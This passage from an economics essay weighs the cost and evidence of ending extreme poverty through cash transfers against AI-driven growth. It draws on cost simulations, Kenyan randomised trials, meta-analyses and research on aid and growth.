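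This is an extrapolation, but it has been stable. The first row below comes from an October 2025 draft. The second comes from the December 2025 version, for which Levitt reports the global figure.

| Version | Countries | Share of the world's poor | Cost in those countries | Multiple of the gap closed | Cost worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 19 | 43% | $149 billion | 5.4 | $335 billion |
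| December 2025 | 23 | 50% | $170 billion | 5.5 | $318 billion |
| September 2026 | 34 | 76% | $211 billion | 4.0 | $304 billion |

The cost for the sample rose because the sample grew, while the worldwide estimate fell by about 9%. The multiple probably dropped because the team added places such as the Congo, Burundi and Madagascar, where more than half the population is poor and giving money without targeting adds little to the cost.

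People have already misquoted these numbers. The Stanford Daily's headline, *$170 billion needed to end poverty, Stanford researchers find*, presents the cost for 23 countries, home to half of the world's poor, as the cost for the whole world. Levitt compares the worldwide $318 billion with $895 billion for a universal basic income, but $170 billion is 19% of $895 billion, so the $895 billion must also be for the 23 countries. A worldwide basic income would cost far more.

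The more important correction is to replace the poverty line of $2.15 a day with today's $3.00 line, which raises the cost across the 34 countries by 64%, to $347 billion. If the same percentage increase holds worldwide, the programme would cost about $500 billion a year, or a little under 0.5% of world GDP. Comparisons of the cost of cash transfers with the benefits of AI should use this figure, because the 811 million people whom AI would have to lift out of poverty are those below the $3.00 line.

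### Would better AI make it cheaper?

Perfect information would save about $159 billion a year in the sample. If AI could supply some of that information, it would benefit the poor, and defenders of rapid progress could fairly cite that benefit.

The evidence suggests that today's methods already extract most of the useful information from the data. More flexible machine learning predicts consumption better, but *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) notes that the gains in targeting are often modest and vary from place to place. Two families with the same roof, livestock and schooling can have very different incomes this month, and no algorithm can tell them apart without new information.

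Satellite images could provide new information. In Togo, Sahoo and colleagues matched surveyed households to features that a Google model had extracted from satellite images. Payments based on the images alone cost 18% more than payments based on household traits. Using both cut the cost by 6%. In slides from December 2025, the extra cost of using images alone was 43%, so this part of the method is improving quickly. The team chose the best of seven versions of the image data, but even the worst would have cost only about 15% more than the best.

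More survey data would also help. Removing a tenth of the data raised costs by 1%. If adding a tenth lowered them by 1%, the world would save about $3 billion a year, and the extra interviews would cost tens of millions. Neither larger surveys nor the satellite model depends on frontier AI, so a slowdown would delay very little of the possible saving.

### People the programme would miss

A poverty rate of 1% would still leave about 80 million people in extreme poverty, and they would be people who look less poor than they are, such as the woman with the metal roof. To reach her, the official would have to pay all 70 people under metal roofs 50 cents a day each. Lifting her out of poverty would therefore cost $35 a day, compared with $1.67 a day for each of the first nine people. Real costs rise in the same way. Sahoo and colleagues write that literally ending extreme poverty would take something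 close to a universal basic income.

The simulation also assumes that officials observe traits, set payments and hand over money in the year of the survey. In practice there is a delay, and a family that looked comfortable in spring may have lost its harvest by autumn. Several surveys are old: South Africa's dates from 2010, Timor-Leste's from 2007, and Sudan's from 2009, long before the war that began there in 2023. The World Bank's 2023 poverty estimates correct for some of this in the global total, but they can't correct for any change in the relationship between traits and consumption.

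Afghanistan, Somalia and South Sudan are missing from the sample because the researchers could not find reliable conversion rates for their currencies. The estimates also depend on the choice of exchange rate. The team used rates meant to reflect what people actually pay for dollars, and at the official rate the cost in Sudan would be more than three times as high. The 95% confidence interval for the $211 billion estimate, $207–215 billion, reflects only the chance of which households ended up in the test data. It does not account for the missing countries or the choice of exchange rate, so it understates the uncertainty about the cost.

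### Extra money and what it would buy

The estimate holds only if the money comes on top of what poor people already receive, because the survey data include the food aid and grants that families were getting at the time. If donors paid for the programme by closing clinics or cancelling food aid, many families would start from a lower level and need larger payments. A government that relabelled its aid budget would therefore not get the simulated result.

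Much of the money would also have to come from abroad. The programme would cost 55% of GDP in the Congo and 89% in Burundi. The simulation assumes that sums like these would not change prices. If cash reaches a remote district and traders can't bring in more grain, grain will cost more, even for families who received no payments. Allen and Gentilini point out in *Cash Transfers and Inflation* that economists know much less about these price effects than about other effects of cash transfers. But a large experiment in Kenya found that the local economy grew by more than the money put into it, and an effect like that would make the cost estimate too high.

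Inflows on this scale could also push up the local currency, so that each dollar buys less. In research that Sahoo and colleagues cite, a central bank that buys foreign currency worth 1% of GDP lowers its own currency's real value by 1.4–1.7%. The programme would cost 16% of GDP in the average country. If the effect works in reverse and stays proportional, an inflow that size would raise the local currency's real value by about a quarter. Nobody has tested the relationship at close to this scale, and the rise would be smaller if recipients bought imported goods. The effect would also differ widely between countries. The programme would cost the most in the Congo, about $32 billion in an economy of $57 billion. It would cost nearly as much in Nigeria, but that is only 6% of Nigeria's GDP.

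Politics could raise the cost further. The team describes the estimate as what is technically feasible, and a formula with 160 inputs is hard to defend to someone whose neighbour gets 40 cents a day more. People might also hide a motorbike or a cow from the assessor, though an experiment in Indonesia found little sign that eligibility rules changed what people chose to buy. Paying by region would remove most of these problems, because everyone in a district would get the same amount and moving house to qualify is difficult. It costs 45% more, which may be reasonable for a scheme that is easier to understand and harder to cheat.

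### Delivery in weak and conflict-hit states

Sahoo and colleagues treat administration as a minor cost. In their Togo example, detailed interviews with about 6,000 households, at $416 each, cost roughly $3 million, and a short questionnaire for every household, at about $8 each, adds $16 million. Together these come to little more than 1% of the $1.5 billion in payments. But the calculation covers only deciding whom to pay, not the staff who hand over money, check that it arrived and deal with complaints.

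Charities that do all of this report much higher costs. Dioptra Consortium's *Stretching aid funds* (2025) covers 79 cash programmes that non-governmental organisations ran in 29 countries. It finds a median cost of 68 cents on top of each dollar delivered, which means 59% of the money reached recipients. Among programmes that spent at least $1 million, the median was 59 cents. GiveDirectly, the charity that Niehaus co-founded, has lower costs, but they are still far above 1%. Its *Rethinking efficiency* reports that about 60% of the budget of its first project in Mozambique reached recipients, partly because it had to open a new country office, and that a later project there reached about 75%. GiveWell's *GiveDirectly — Pilots of Cash Transfer Program Variations, November 2025* (2025), a grant write-up by a charity evaluator, gives 70–80% for three small pilots in Malawi, Mozambique and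 Uganda.

Neither set of numbers fits a programme worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The Togo figures come from an efficient state, and the charities run small projects that each carry the full cost of an office, a team and an evaluation. Overheads in the Dioptra data fall as programmes grow, pay more per household and last longer, and the simulated programme would do all three. But the charities' experience may be the better guide for many of the people concerned, because most extremely poor people have lived in fragile or conflict-affected countries since 2022, according to the World Bank's *WBG Poverty and Inequality Update Fall 2025* (2025). The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) projects that by 2030, 87% of extremely poor people will live in such countries, in Sub-Saharan Africa, or both.

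If half of the money goes to fragile countries and costs 59 cents per dollar to deliver, and the other half costs 3 cents per dollar, the $304 billion programme costs roughly $400 billion, or 0.37% of world GDP. On the same assumptions, the $500 billion version for the $3.00 line costs about $650 billion, or 0.6%, which is about twice the headline figure. This calculation probably overstates the cost, because it applies the overheads of million-dollar projects to a scheme thousands of times larger.

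Remote methods could cut overheads, but they can increase the risk of fraud. In 2025 GiveDirectly delivered $146 million to 439,000 people and lost a known 0.27% of it to fraud, including theft after the money arrived, according to its *Risk report 2025*. The charity found higher risks in the Congo, where it chose and paid recipients remotely, and blamed the loss of direct contact. A programme that picked families by satellite and paid them by phone would need to solve that problem in the countries where it would save the most.

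War makes all of this harder, but not always impossible. The International Food Policy Research Institute's *Can digital cash transfers serve those in active conflict zones* (2026) reports that digital payments in Sudan could reach people during the fighting. The money protected vulnerable households from worsening hunger, especially in the most dangerous areas, though the effect varied with place and household.

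## Experiments that gave poor households money

The cost simulations count a dollar given to a poor family as a dollar added to its living standard that year, and they leave out any later effects. Whether cash is a real alternative to the growth that AI leaders promise, and whether its yearly cost would ever fall, depends on how families use the money and how they are living a few years later.

Economists have used randomised trials to study what happens when poor households get money. A lottery decides who gets it, so the groups differ only by luck, and any later difference too big to be chance must come from the money.

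### The first Kenyan trial

Much of the best evidence comes from GiveDirectly's work in rural Kenya. Between 2011 and 2013, the charity sent money to randomly chosen poor households through M-Pesa, a Kenyan service for storing and sending money by phone. The sample was 1,440 households in 120 villages, according to *Improving Economic and Psychological Well-being through Unconditional Cash Transfer in Kenya*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials.

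In *The short-term impact of unconditional cash transfers to the poor*, Haushofer and Shapiro compared households that received $404 or $1,525 in PPP dollars, either all at once or in monthly instalments. Nine months after the payments began, recipient households consumed $193 a month, 22% more than the $158 in the comparison group. Households paid all at once were more likely to own large durable goods at the end, which suggests that those paid monthly found it hard to save for them.

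Haushofer and Shapiro went back about three years after the payments. Recipients still owned more than the comparison households, but most of their gains in income and consumption had disappeared.

### What happened to the neighbours

A second GiveDirectly trial, which ran from 2014 to 2017, was large enough to change whole local economies. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, followed 653 villages in Siaya County, western Kenya. More than 10,500 households with thatched roofs each received about $1,000 in nominal terms ($1,871 PPP) over eight months, which is three-quarters of what such a household spends in a year. To see how far the effects spread, the researchers varied the share of villages that got money, which was two-thirds in some clusters and one-third in others.

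Researchers typically interviewed households 19 months after payments began in their area. Recipients and households that had received nothing were both spending about 13% more than they otherwise would have.

The neighbours earned more, mostly in wages. They had not received a share of the money or run down their savings. Local shops and mills had plenty of spare capacity, since the typical business was one person serving about two customers an hour, so they could sell more at little extra cost. Business revenue rose by 65% in the villages that got cash and by 48% in those that didn't. Prices rose by only 0.1% on average, and by less than 1% even in the months when the most money arrived.

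From these data, Egger and colleagues estimated the *local multiplier*, the amount the local economy grows for each dollar transferred into it. Recipients spent about 93 cents of each dollar within 27 months. Up to a fifth of that paid for goods from outside the area, which left about 76 cents as local income. If everyone who earns that income also spends 76 cents of each dollar locally, the next person receives 58 cents, the next 44, and so on. The total is 0.76 ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about $3.20 of extra output for each dollar transferred. The researchers then measured the growth directly and got $2.58 by adding up spending and $2.47 by adding up incomes.

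These estimates are imprecise. The standard error on their average is 1.39, so the data can't firmly rule out a multiplier below 1. The researchers also had few interviews from the first nine months. Leaving that period out cuts the two estimates to 2.1 and 1.4, and filling the gap with data from the earlier Kenyan trial raises the spending estimate to 3.1. The money fairly clearly helped people who didn't receive it, but the multiplier is too uncertain to justify dividing the cost of a global programme by 2.5.

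The gains were also small compared with the poverty line. The average household in the comparison villages spent roughly $1.60 per person per day in PPP terms, so the neighbours' 13% gain comes to about 21 cents per person per day. Most of that gain went to families who were already better off than the recipients.

### Infant deaths

The same research group later returned to these villages to ask about births and deaths, and collected records of more than 100,000 births (Walker, Shankar and colleagues, 2025, *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?*). In recipient households with a pregnancy during the payment period, 48% fewer babies died before their first birthday, a fall of over 19 deaths per thousand births. Deaths before the age of five fell by 45%. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported that the money averted an estimated 86 deaths. Its statement that 45% more children reached their fifth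 birthday must be a mistake for 45% fewer deaths, because most children in these villages would have survived without the money.

Part of the explanation is that hospital births rose by 45%. Around the time of birth, women in recipient households also worked about half as much as other women, or 24 fewer hours a week, in a place where many do heavy physical work until late in pregnancy. Deaths from birth complications and similar causes fell by 75%. A change in who had children does not seem to explain the fall in deaths. Births rose by about 10% for a while, but the fall in deaths was largest where the pregnancy had begun before the family knew it would be paid.

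The effect faded quickly when the cash arrived more than three months from the birth, and it disappeared if the last payment came before the third trimester. The programme transferred about $10.5 million, or around $120,000 for each infant death averted, though saving infants was not its only purpose. Walker and colleagues calculate that paying only women in late pregnancy would be about as cost-effective as several health measures that the World Health Organization recommends.

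Deaths fell most in households whose consumption rose least. A mother who used the money to take three months off from carrying water would not appear richer in a household survey, so the poverty rate would not reflect one of the money's best effects.

### A lump sum or a regular income

Poor people could use cash to start businesses and then might not need more. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, tested which kind of payment makes this most likely. They divided 295 villages in two Kenyan counties into four groups. In three of the groups, GiveDirectly paid every adult, rich or poor.

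| Group | Villages | Payment to each adult | Total per adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 100 | Nothing | $0 |
| Lump sum | 71 | One sum, in two instalments | About $500 |
| Two-year income | 80 | $0.75 a day, paid monthly | About $550 |
| Twelve-year income | 44 | $0.75 a day, paid monthly | About $3,300 |

The researchers surveyed the villages in late 2019 and early 2020, when adults in all three paid groups had received about the same amount of money. In the group promised payments for twelve years, the number of businesses outside farming had risen by 25% and their net revenue had nearly doubled. People worked as much as before, but more of them worked for themselves. Total consumption rose by only 5%, and almost all of the increase was food.

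The lump sum did at least as much for businesses as the promise of twelve years of income, and both did more than the two-year income. OPB's *It's one of the biggest experiments in fighting global poverty* (2023) reported that lump-sum recipients did best, but their lead over the twelve-year group was small enough to be due to chance. Only their lead over the two-year group was clear.

Banerjee and colleagues explain this with a model in which starting a good business takes a large initial investment, people cannot borrow, and savings lose value. Suppose a woman needs $400 to open a shop. With a lump sum, she can open it immediately. On 75 cents a day, she would have to save every cent for about a year and a half. That is worth doing if she expects twelve years of payments, but on the two-year plan the payments would stop soon after she had saved enough. Consistent with this, people in the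 twelve-year group joined savings clubs much more often than people in the other groups.

*Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2020) reports that recipients lost the extra income from their new businesses when Covid-19 arrived, but were still somewhat less likely than other villagers to be hungry, ill or depressed. The lump sum had done less for mental health than the monthly payments. A family that has put everything into a shop has nothing to fall back on, so a lump sum is probably better than monthly payments for raising incomes but worse for protecting people from bad years.

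### Who gains most

The poorest families do not seem to gain the most from cash. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) used machine learning on data from the 653-village trial to predict how poor each household would be without the money and how much the money would raise its living standard. Every household in this sample had a thatched roof, so the comparison is between poor and somewhat less poor households.

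The 2022 version of *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* reports that consumption rose 64% more in the half of households predicted to gain most than in the half predicted to be poorest. Large households and those headed by middle-aged adults tended to gain more. The poorest households were more likely to have very young or old heads. Haushofer and colleagues conclude against giving only to the poorest unless one has an extreme preference for redistribution.

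That conclusion makes sense for a charity trying to do the most good with a fixed budget. It doesn't help someone who wants to end extreme poverty, because that means reaching the old widow as well as the middle-aged couple with a plan for a shop. The payment rule in *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* gives the most money to people who seem poorest, and on the Kenyan evidence they may be the least able to use it to raise their own income. The paper suggests that future programmes could give large first payments to people likely to "graduate", or stop needing support. The others would probably need payments for life.

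### Cows, coaching and poverty traps

Some programmes try to make the gains last by giving more than money. In a *graduation* programme, a very poor family receives a productive asset such as a cow or goats, training in how to look after it, and a small allowance so that they don't have to sell the asset to buy food. A coach visits regularly, and the family usually gets a place to save money.

Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2015), in *A multifaceted program causes lasting progress for the very poor*, tested this package on about 10,500 households in Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan and Peru. Three years after families received the assets, they were consuming roughly 5% more than comparison families. This gain is modest for such an intensive programme, but it was still present a year after the programme ended. The estimated benefits exceeded the costs everywhere except Honduras,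 where many families had received chickens that died of disease.

The case for a large one-off transfer rests on the idea of a *poverty trap*, in which people stay poor because they start out poor. If a family needs a cow, a shed and a cart to make a living from milk, one that can afford only the cow may end up selling it. The strongest evidence comes from Bangladesh, where Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do People Stay Poor?*, followed 6,000 very poor households for 11 years after a large asset programme. Families whose assets, including the gift, exceeded a threshold accumulated more and moved into better work, while those who remained below it slid back. If most poor people were in such a trap, one large enough transfer could end their poverty for good, and the annual cost would fall quickly.

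But how much each Bangladeshi family owned before the programme was not random, and families that owned a little more may also have been more skilled or healthier. A trial in southern Egypt gave some families a full package and others half. On average, the researchers found no sign of a poverty trap, and half-size packages did as much good per dollar as full-size ones.

World Bank researchers distinguish two kinds of poverty trap. Some families have too little money, and a larger payment would free them. Others face several obstacles at once, such as a lack of skills, savings and customers, and need a broader programme. The researchers pooled 38 estimates from 14 countries and found that broader programmes had longer-lasting effects but did less per dollar over the periods that trials usually cover.

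### How long one payment lasts

Results vary between trials, so the best guide is a *meta-analysis*, which statistically pools many studies. Leight, Hirvonen and Zafar (2024), in *The Effectiveness of Cash and Cash Plus Interventions on Livelihoods Outcomes*, pooled 104 studies from 43 countries. Households consumed $1.50 to $2 more each month, in PPP dollars, for every $100 they had received in total. The studies usually measured this about two years after the first payment.

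The average programme lasted 19 months. Researchers who followed up after a programme ended did so 13 months later on average, and found little sign that the gains had shrunk. Leight and colleagues therefore assume that the effect lasts about two and three-quarter years, which implies a total of roughly $50 of extra consumption per $100 given. Under other assumptions, the total is between $40 and $70.

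So measured consumption rises by only about half of what the simulated programme assumes. Some of the other half buys things that consumption surveys count poorly. In the 653-village trial, recipients spent 64 cents of each dollar on everyday goods and much of the rest on houses and furniture. Some families also make investments that pay off late or not at all, and some money never arrives. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* instead counts the living standard a family could reach if it spent the whole transfer, which is reasonable because a family that buys a metal roof instead of food prefers the roof. But official poverty rates would probably fall less than the simulation predicts.

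The real average may be lower still, because Leight and colleagues found strong signs that researchers publish disappointing results less often. Lump sums generally raised consumption less than regular payments did, as one would expect if people invest more of a lump sum. Adding livelihood support such as training or livestock raised monthly consumption by another $4 to $5 per $100, but the cost of these programmes can equal or exceed the value of their benefits.

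In *Unconditional Cash Transfers*, Crosta, Karlan and colleagues (2024) reviewed 115 studies of 72 programmes in 34 countries, all randomised trials of cash given without conditions. They found that after two years the gains in consumption from finished programmes shrink modestly, while the gains in assets hold. They also report detecting no fading in consumption, so the decline must be small or uncertain. Doubling a payment roughly doubled its effect, which counts a little against poverty traps, though they call this a weak test because the threshold for escaping a trap could differ from family to family.

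Few of these studies run past four years, and the results of those that do are mixed. In Rwanda, the benefits of a GiveDirectly payment roughly halved between 18 months and three and a half years afterwards. In Zambia, where recipients had been living on about 30 cents a day, large gains mostly disappeared soon after the payments stopped. *How programme design and local context shape the lasting effects of cash* lists other transfer programmes whose gains persisted, and graduation programmes that still raised consumption four to ten years later. Idris (2025) reviewed low- and middle-income countries in *Long-Term Positive Impacts of Cash Transfer Programmes in LMICs* and found very limited evidence on long-term effects, but that evidence suggested better health and schooling, which could help the next generation earn more.

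Most programmes have also been too small to end recipients' poverty. The typical one in Leight and colleagues' sample gave a household $850 in total. At their estimated rate, that adds 8 to 11 cents a day for each member of a family of five, while the average person in extreme poverty is $1.05 a day below the poverty line.

On this evidence, ending poverty with cash would require annual spending that shrinks slowly. The programme for today's $3.00-a-day poverty line would cost about $500 billion in its first year. If the annual cost never fell, funding it permanently would take an endowment of $12.5 trillion earning 4% a year after inflation. If enough recipients stopped needing payments for the cost to fall by 5% a year, $5.6 trillion would be enough. Nobody yet knows which figure is closer, because so few trials have followed families for long enough.

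This uncertainty matters less for the argument about slowing AI, because researchers have measured gains from cash over periods longer than a delay of a year or two. Cash doesn't need to have permanent effects to help poor people through such a delay. It would need them to match a technology that raised poor people's own incomes for good.

### Beyond the villages

The Kenyan evidence is less varied than the number of papers suggests. The studies of neighbours, infant deaths and who gains most all use the same 653 villages in Siaya County. The first GiveDirectly trial and part of the basic income trial took place elsewhere in Siaya. Paul Niehaus, the GiveDirectly co-founder, is an author of three of these studies. The researchers registered plans for their main analyses in advance, which limits how much anyone could steer the results. Still, a finding from one county may not hold in northern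 Nigeria.

It is harder to tell whether the results would hold across a whole country. In the villages that got money, the transfers came to about 16% of local output in the peak year, much the same share as the simulated global programme would be in the average country. But they were less than 0.1% of Kenya's output, and Siaya's traders could restock from the rest of the country without exchanging shillings for another currency. A whole country that received transfers worth 16% of its output would have to import more, and its currency could rise. Egger and colleagues point out that working in one region let them leave exchange rates and central-bank policy out of the analysis, so the trial provides no evidence about either.

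Even small programmes can raise prices. Egger and colleagues cite a study in the Philippines in which the price of protein-rich foods rose 5 to 7%, and one in Mexico in which prices rose noticeably only in remote villages. In Leight and colleagues' data, government programmes, which run at the relevant scale, tended to raise consumption less than charities' programmes did, though the pattern was not consistent.

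The trials also relied on payment systems that many poor places lack. By 2014 an estimated 96% of Kenyan households had a mobile money account, so GiveDirectly could pay people in remote villages cheaply. Only 14 of Leight and colleagues' 104 studies took place in fragile or conflict-affected countries. Effects there were not clearly different from those elsewhere, but 14 studies are too few to rule out a difference, and researchers can only run trials in places calm enough for interviewers to work.

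Trials also begin only after someone has agreed to fund them. To run the twelve-year arm of the basic income experiment, GiveDirectly needed funders to commit to payments for about 5,000 people in 44 villages. Ending extreme poverty would require taxpayers or philanthropists to make a similar commitment to hundreds of millions of people, most of them in other countries, and to keep it through recessions at home.

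## National records of growth, aid and giving

National records cover whole populations for decades, while trials follow a few thousand families for a few years. Some records show extreme poverty nearly disappearing from a country, which no trial has produced. National records are harder to interpret than trials, because growth and foreign aid were not randomly assigned.

*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* estimates that the share of humanity living on less than $2.15 a day fell from 41% in 1981 to 8% in 2024. Most of that fall happened alongside economic growth. This is AI leaders' best historical argument that AI will end poverty, since a technology that speeds up growth might reduce poverty elsewhere, as growth did in much of Asia.

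### How far growth reduces poverty

In the 1990s, more than two-thirds of people in China and Indonesia lived in extreme poverty, and today fewer than 10% do (Max Roser, *The end of progress against extreme poverty?*, Our World in Data, 2025). India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and the Philippines also grew strongly, and poverty there fell quickly. Worldwide, the number of people in extreme poverty has fallen by an average of about 115,000 a day since 1990.

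How much a given amount of growth reduces poverty depends on how far below the poverty line poor people are. If everyone's income in a country rises by 10%, anyone who had at least $2.73 a day crosses the $3.00 line, but someone who had $1.50 now has only $1.65. The poverty rate therefore falls sharply if most poor people are just under the line and barely changes if most are near $1.50.

Inequality matters for the same reason. In a very unequal country, poor people receive a small part of national income, so an equal percentage rise for everyone brings them only a few cents. Economists measure inequality with the *Gini coefficient*, G, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has everything. Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, fitted a simple rule to data from developing countries in *Pro-Poor Growth* (2004):

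percentage fall in the poverty rate for each 1% rise in average income ≈ 9.3 × (1 − G)³

In a fairly equal country, with a Gini of 0.3, each 1% of growth per person cuts the poverty rate by about 3.2% of its current level. At a Gini of 0.6, close to South Africa's, the cut is about 0.6%. If 40% of a country's people are poor, 1% growth would lower the rate to 38.7% in the equal country and 39.8% in the unequal one. At 3% growth per person a year, the equal country would halve its poverty rate in about seven years and the unequal one in about 38. This rule describes an average, and individual countries differ widely from it. It also assumes that inequality stays the same. Poverty falls less if growth goes mostly to the rich, and more if it goes mostly to small farmers.

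On average, the poor have shared in growth. David Dollar and Aart Kraay compared 92 countries over four decades in *Growth Is Good for the Poor* (2002) and found that the incomes of the poorest fifth rose at about the same rate as average income. This supports the second premise of the argument against an AI slowdown, that the gains will reach the poorest people. But Dollar and Kraay compared people within the same country. Growth in Japan did not raise incomes in Chad at the same rate, and most owners of AI companies do not live in the same countries as the extremely poor.

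Even very fast growth takes time to end poverty. In *Shortfall of Domestic Resources to Eradicate Extreme Poverty by 2030*, a World Inequality Lab paper, Fabre (2024) projected the poverty rate at the $2.15 line, assuming that everyone's income within a country grows at the same rate. With 3% growth per person in every country from 2022 to 2030, incomes would rise by 27% and the poverty rate would fall from 7.3% to 5.2%. With 7% growth, the fastest any country achieved over the 2010s, incomes would rise by 72% and the poverty rate would still be between 2% and 3%. Amodei's dream scenario of 20% growth is nearly three times that pace and has no historical precedent.

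### Why progress may stall

Roser expects progress against poverty to stop because most poor people now live in economies that have not grown for a long time, whereas most used to live in Asian economies that went on to grow. In Madagascar, GDP per person is about the same as in 1950, so the number of extremely poor people has risen with the population. More than half of the people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Mozambique, Malawi, Burundi and the Central African Republic are also extremely poor.

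World Bank researchers made the projections that Roser uses. They start with the latest survey of each country's incomes and adjust every income for expected growth. Up to 2030 they use official growth forecasts, and after that they assume each country keeps its average growth rate from 2015 to 2024. In the projection Roser published in November 2025, the number of poor people falls from 831 million in 2025 to 793 million in 2030 and rises afterwards. The Bank's 2026 report instead projects a rise by 2030.

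These numbers are uncertain. Nigeria, which has one of the largest poor populations, last held a census in 2006, and if officials have overestimated its population since then, both the current count and the projected rise are too high. More importantly, projections of this kind don't account for countries breaking out of stagnation. Someone who had extrapolated China's record in the mid-1970s would have forecast mass poverty there for generations. Roser calls the figures projections of current trends rather than predictions, and points out that many countries escaped poverty because their trends changed.

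AI could break the trend in Madagascar, but so could a better government, a port or the end of a war. A commentator in The Independent credits the reductions in poverty in India, Ghana, South Korea, China and Vietnam to markets at home, access to markets abroad, better governance and money sent home by migrants. The commentator also notes that fewer than 10% of extremely poor people lived in conflict-affected states in 1990, compared with more than half in 2024.

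Growth will not soon make the cash alternative much cheaper either. When Sahoo and colleagues used a different set of forecasts, the yearly cost of their simulated programme at the $2.15 line fell by only 17% between 2023 and 2030.

### The argument that only growth works

Lant Pritchett, a development economist, thinks people who want to help the poor focus far too much on transfers and other targeted programmes. In *Economic Growth Is Enough and Only Economic Growth Is Enough* (2022), Pritchett and Addison Lewis compared countries' poverty rates with their median consumption, the level that half the population falls below. The median alone accounts for almost all of the difference in poverty between countries. Every country with a very low median has mass extreme poverty, whatever programmes it runs, and no country with a high median does.

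The sizes of the gains make this plausible. The typical cash programme in the trials added 8 to 11 cents a day for each family member. Consumption in East Asia grew by about 6% a year from 2000 to 2019, and at that rate a person living on $2 a day would have ended up with about $6. No transfer programme has raised consumption across a whole country by a similar amount.

Pritchett also objects to the poverty line. The title of a 2024 paper describes dollar-a-day poverty as a "mileage marker, not the destination". Transfers look like a serious alternative to growth if the goal is to lift people just over $3.00 a day. But raising them to something closer to living standards in Portugal or Malaysia through transfers would cost an enormous amount each year, and only growth can do it. AI leaders who promise abundance are talking about this more ambitious goal, so Pritchett's argument helps them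 on this point.

The close match between median income and the poverty rate is partly arithmetic, because both are features of the same distribution of incomes. The match also can't show what transfers on a much larger scale would do, because no poor country has ever received them. And knowing that growth ends poverty is different from knowing how to cause growth. Economists have advised Madagascar for decades, and it is still poor.

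Pritchett's case may not apply to AI, even if nearly all of it is right. The growth that ended poverty happened inside poor countries, where millions of people moved from farms into factories and offices. His evidence cannot establish whether AI would produce that kind of growth there.

### What aid has done

Foreign aid is the closest historical precedent for a large transfer from rich countries to poor ones. Economists have compared aid and growth across countries for more than fifty years, with disappointing results. Craig Burnside and David Dollar reported in *Aid, Policies, and Growth* (2000) that aid raised growth in countries with good economic policies, and the finding influenced donors. William Easterly, Ross Levine and David Roodman then repeated the analysis with more countries and years, and the result did not hold. Raghuram Rajan and Arvind Subramanian tried many periods, types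 of aid and statistical methods in *Aid and Growth* (2008) and found no robust effect in either direction.

It is hard to tell from national records whether aid raises growth, mainly because donors send more money to countries in trouble. A drought both slows growth and attracts aid, so the raw data can make helpful aid look harmful. Other donors reward countries that are already doing well, which can make aid look more helpful than it is. Growth also varies a lot from year to year for other reasons, so a modest benefit would be hard to detect. Much aid was never meant to raise growth within a few years. Vaccinating a baby, for example, may add to output, but only once the child is old enough to work.

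*The Effect of Aid on Economic Growth* (Sebastian Galiani and colleagues, 2017) avoids part of this problem by studying countries that crossed the income threshold for the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries. Countries that cross it tend to lose aid, from that fund and from other donors, for a reason that has little to do with a sudden change in need. In 35 countries that crossed the threshold between 1987 and 2010, growth slowed as aid fell. An extra 1% of national income in aid appeared to add about a third of a percentage point to yearly growth per person. That is a substantial effect, but it comes from countries that had been doing well enough to cross the threshold, and most people in extreme poverty now live in other countries.

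For a cash programme on the scale of *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, the exchange rate may be a bigger worry. In "Dutch disease", named after the Netherlands' experience with natural gas, people spend an inflow of foreign money on local services, which raises wages and the currency until exporters can no longer compete. *Aid, Dutch disease, and manufacturing growth* (Rajan and Subramanian, 2011) compared industries within countries, which removes anything that affects the whole economy equally. In countries that received more aid, the industries that usually export grew more slowly than the others, and the cause seemed to be an overvalued currency. Much of East Asia grew by exporting manufactured goods, so a large enough flow of cash could reduce poverty this year but slow the growth that would have ended it.

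The size of the effect is uncertain. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* cites research in which foreign investors bought bonds worth 0.09% of GDP and the currency rose by 1% within days as a result, with only part of the rise fading over the next year. Nobody can sensibly extrapolate from that to an inflow of 16% of GDP. But the average country in the Sahoo team's sample already receives aid worth 7% of its GDP, so the programme would take inflows well beyond anything most governments have managed.

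Some aid never reaches the people it is for. In *Elite Capture of Foreign Aid* (2022), Jørgen Juel Andersen, Niels Johannesen and Bob Rijkers matched World Bank payments to 22 highly aid-dependent countries with data on foreign bank deposits. In the quarters when a country received a payment, its residents' deposits rose in places known for bank secrecy, such as Switzerland, but not in other financial centres. The increase equalled about 7.5% of the aid. The data don't name the account holders, but poor people are unlikely to have accounts in these places. The study can't rule out every other explanation, since a crisis might bring in aid and lead rich people to move their savings abroad at the same time, but the timing fits diversion better.

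A loss of 7.5% would add about 8% to the cost of a cash programme, less than the delivery costs that charities report. But the share diverted tended to be higher in countries that depended more on aid, and the simulated programme would make many countries much more dependent. Payments sent straight to people's phones give officials fewer chances to take a cut, but they don't stop a government from spending less of its own money on the same villages.

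Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) extends the concern about corruption to technology. Where a small group runs the state for its own benefit, both aid and new technology tend to strengthen that group. The Democratic Republic of Congo dominates the world's supply of cobalt, which the computing and energy industries need, yet it remains among the poorest countries. Corruption is therefore a reason for caution about both cash and AI, and gives little reason to favour one over the other.

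All of this is weaker evidence about cash than it appears to be, because most aid was spent on other things. The failure of a dam in 1985, for example, is very weak evidence of what a mother in Siaya would do with $1,000. GiveDirectly (2023) estimated that cash transfers made up less than 5% of official aid, though the charity has an interest in seeing that share rise.

### What poor countries could pay themselves

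If aid is unreliable, poor countries might fund the payments from their own taxes. But the simulated programme would cost 16% of GDP in the average country that Sahoo and colleagues studied. They cite historical data on 18 countries, where tax revenue took a hundred years to rise from 8% to 25% of GDP. A country facing the average cost would need to raise its tax revenue by almost that much at once and spend all of the increase on the payments.

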